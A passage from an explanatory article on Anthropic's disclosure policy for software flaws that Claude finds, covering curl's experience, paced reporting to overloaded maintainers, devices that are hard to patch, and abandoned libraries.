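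Mythos Preview's four false alarms in curl were similar. Three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. But KIberblick also quotes Stenberg as saying that the scanner had found "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". A project that refuses unreviewed reports could miss a flaw like that, or learn of it only after someone at one of the outside firms has checked it.

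Curl's developers dealt with 30 of the 41 real bugs within 13 days, well inside the 45 days that Anthropic now allows for less serious flaws. They worked "fiercely" to do so and had not yet looked at the 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg may leave the scheme if the findings stay so trivial. But he thinks other people with AI models would probably have found and reported the same bugs separately, and one batch is easier to manage than dozens of reports from strangers.

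Unreviewed findings have no disclosure deadline. Pogorelec reported in October that if Anthropic later confirms one through its usual process, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers. For findings confirmed in 2027, the period will presumably be 30 or 45 days. Maintainers can therefore set weak reports aside, but KIberblick points out that a real flaw can then sit in a full inbox with no publication date and nobody following up.

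KIberblick also objects that the service helps the projects that need it least. Anthropic built it for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports, and recognises that many others are overwhelmed. For those others, someone has to check the findings first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft tried this, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects. That is about 16 reports per project, which a small team has some chance of handling.

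### Does an agreed pace keep flaws secret for longer?

When Anthropic and a project agree on a pace, it applies to all flaws except those being actively exploited. The time the other flaws spend waiting their turn doesn't count towards the deadline.

Suppose Claude has found ten serious flaws in the image library, and the volunteers agree to take two a month from January 4. Anthropic sends the last two reports on May 4, with a deadline of June 3. By then, it will have known about those two flaws for 150 days, 60 more than if it had sent all ten reports in January under the old 90-day deadline. For each of the two, the chance that someone else finds it before Anthropic reports it is 53% if the rediscovery rate is 90% a year, and under 5% if the rate is 13%.

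If Anthropic sent all ten flaws in January and the volunteers could fix only two a month, it would publish the other eight unfixed on February 3. Sending them at the agreed pace avoids this, and in effect gives an overloaded project a longer deadline than the official 30 days.

But with a full list instead of two reports, the volunteers might notice that six of the ten flaws are in code for an old image format that hardly anyone uses, and remove that code in an afternoon. They could also choose which flaws to fix first. Anthropic could send a short summary of all ten at the start and the full reports at the agreed pace, though a summary could leak as well.

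Anthropic considers both the severity of its findings and the maintainers' workload when it decides whom to contact. It makes sense to report the worst flaws first so that they wait least, but holding back reports from busy maintainers is riskier. The busiest maintainers tend to look after prominent projects that many people are scanning, so the flaws Anthropic holds back longest may be the ones others are most likely to find. Anthropic doesn't publish how long it delays reports to accommodate workload, so outsiders can't tell whether the pace agreed with maintainers adds days or months.

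### Software that is hard to fix

Anthropic's promise of a separate timeline for hard-to-deploy software is difficult to keep when the flaw is in a free library inside someone else's equipment. Suppose a water plant's control panel uses the image library. The volunteers release a patch on January 14, ten days after the report, and have no reason to ask for more time. Anthropic's post-patch wait ends on February 13, but the panel's maker still has to test the new version with the plant's machinery, and the plant can't install it until a shutdown in May.

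Anthropic can extend the wait in such a case if it knows that the panel exists, but even the volunteers probably don't know that, since anyone can use their code without telling them. An extension until May would protect the plant only from attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch. An early private warning would help more, because the plant's operators could then disconnect the panel from the internet. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another Anthropic programme, with 11 firms, that brings Claude to people who defend industrial equipment. Those firms could pass on such warnings, but the plant would still have to wait for its shutdown to install the patch.

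Some devices never get a patch. If the maker of a security camera has stopped issuing updates, extending the deadline won't help the owners, who need to hear about the flaw so that they can unplug or replace the camera. Many won't hear about it, because few people read security advisories for their cameras.

A flaw in an internet protocol is hard to keep secret because so many people have to know about it. The vendors' changes must all work together, and the engineers who write internet standards do most of their work on public mailing lists. Vendors can prepare a temporary workaround in private, but keeping the flaw secret for long becomes less realistic with each company that joins. OpenAI's proposal for telling affected organisations in stages would suit these flaws better than a fixed 30 days.

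A flaw in an abandoned project may never get a fix. By November, maintainers had not replied to 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. Some of those reports were recent, and some maintainers may have fixed the flaw without replying, but other projects may no longer have a maintainer. An external coordinator can find a maintainer who has changed email address but can't replace one who has quit. More time won't produce a fix for an abandoned project, so waiting 90 days would mostly delay the warning to users.

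Publishing a flaw in a library that has no maintainer gives its users a reason to switch to another library or find someone to repair it. Anthropic's policy provides for sending Claude's suggested patch to the maintainer, but not for releasing it to users when there is no maintainer. If the patch were released, a Linux distributor could review it and add it to its own copy of the library.

Sometimes the best fix is to delete the code. Greg Kroah-Hartman removed vme_user, a little-used kernel driver, after people used language models to find bugs in it. The kernel's rules no longer require private reports for bugs in files that have one maintainer and haven't changed for over a year. An independent library is harder to retire, because no one can remove it from all the programs that contain a copy. When Wellnhofer stopped giving security flaws in libxml2 special treatment, Michael Catanzaro,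 a developer on the GNOME desktop project, argued that wealthy companies that depend on the library should help maintain it. Otherwise, he warned, its flaws would "surely reach the disclosure deadline (whatever it is set to)".
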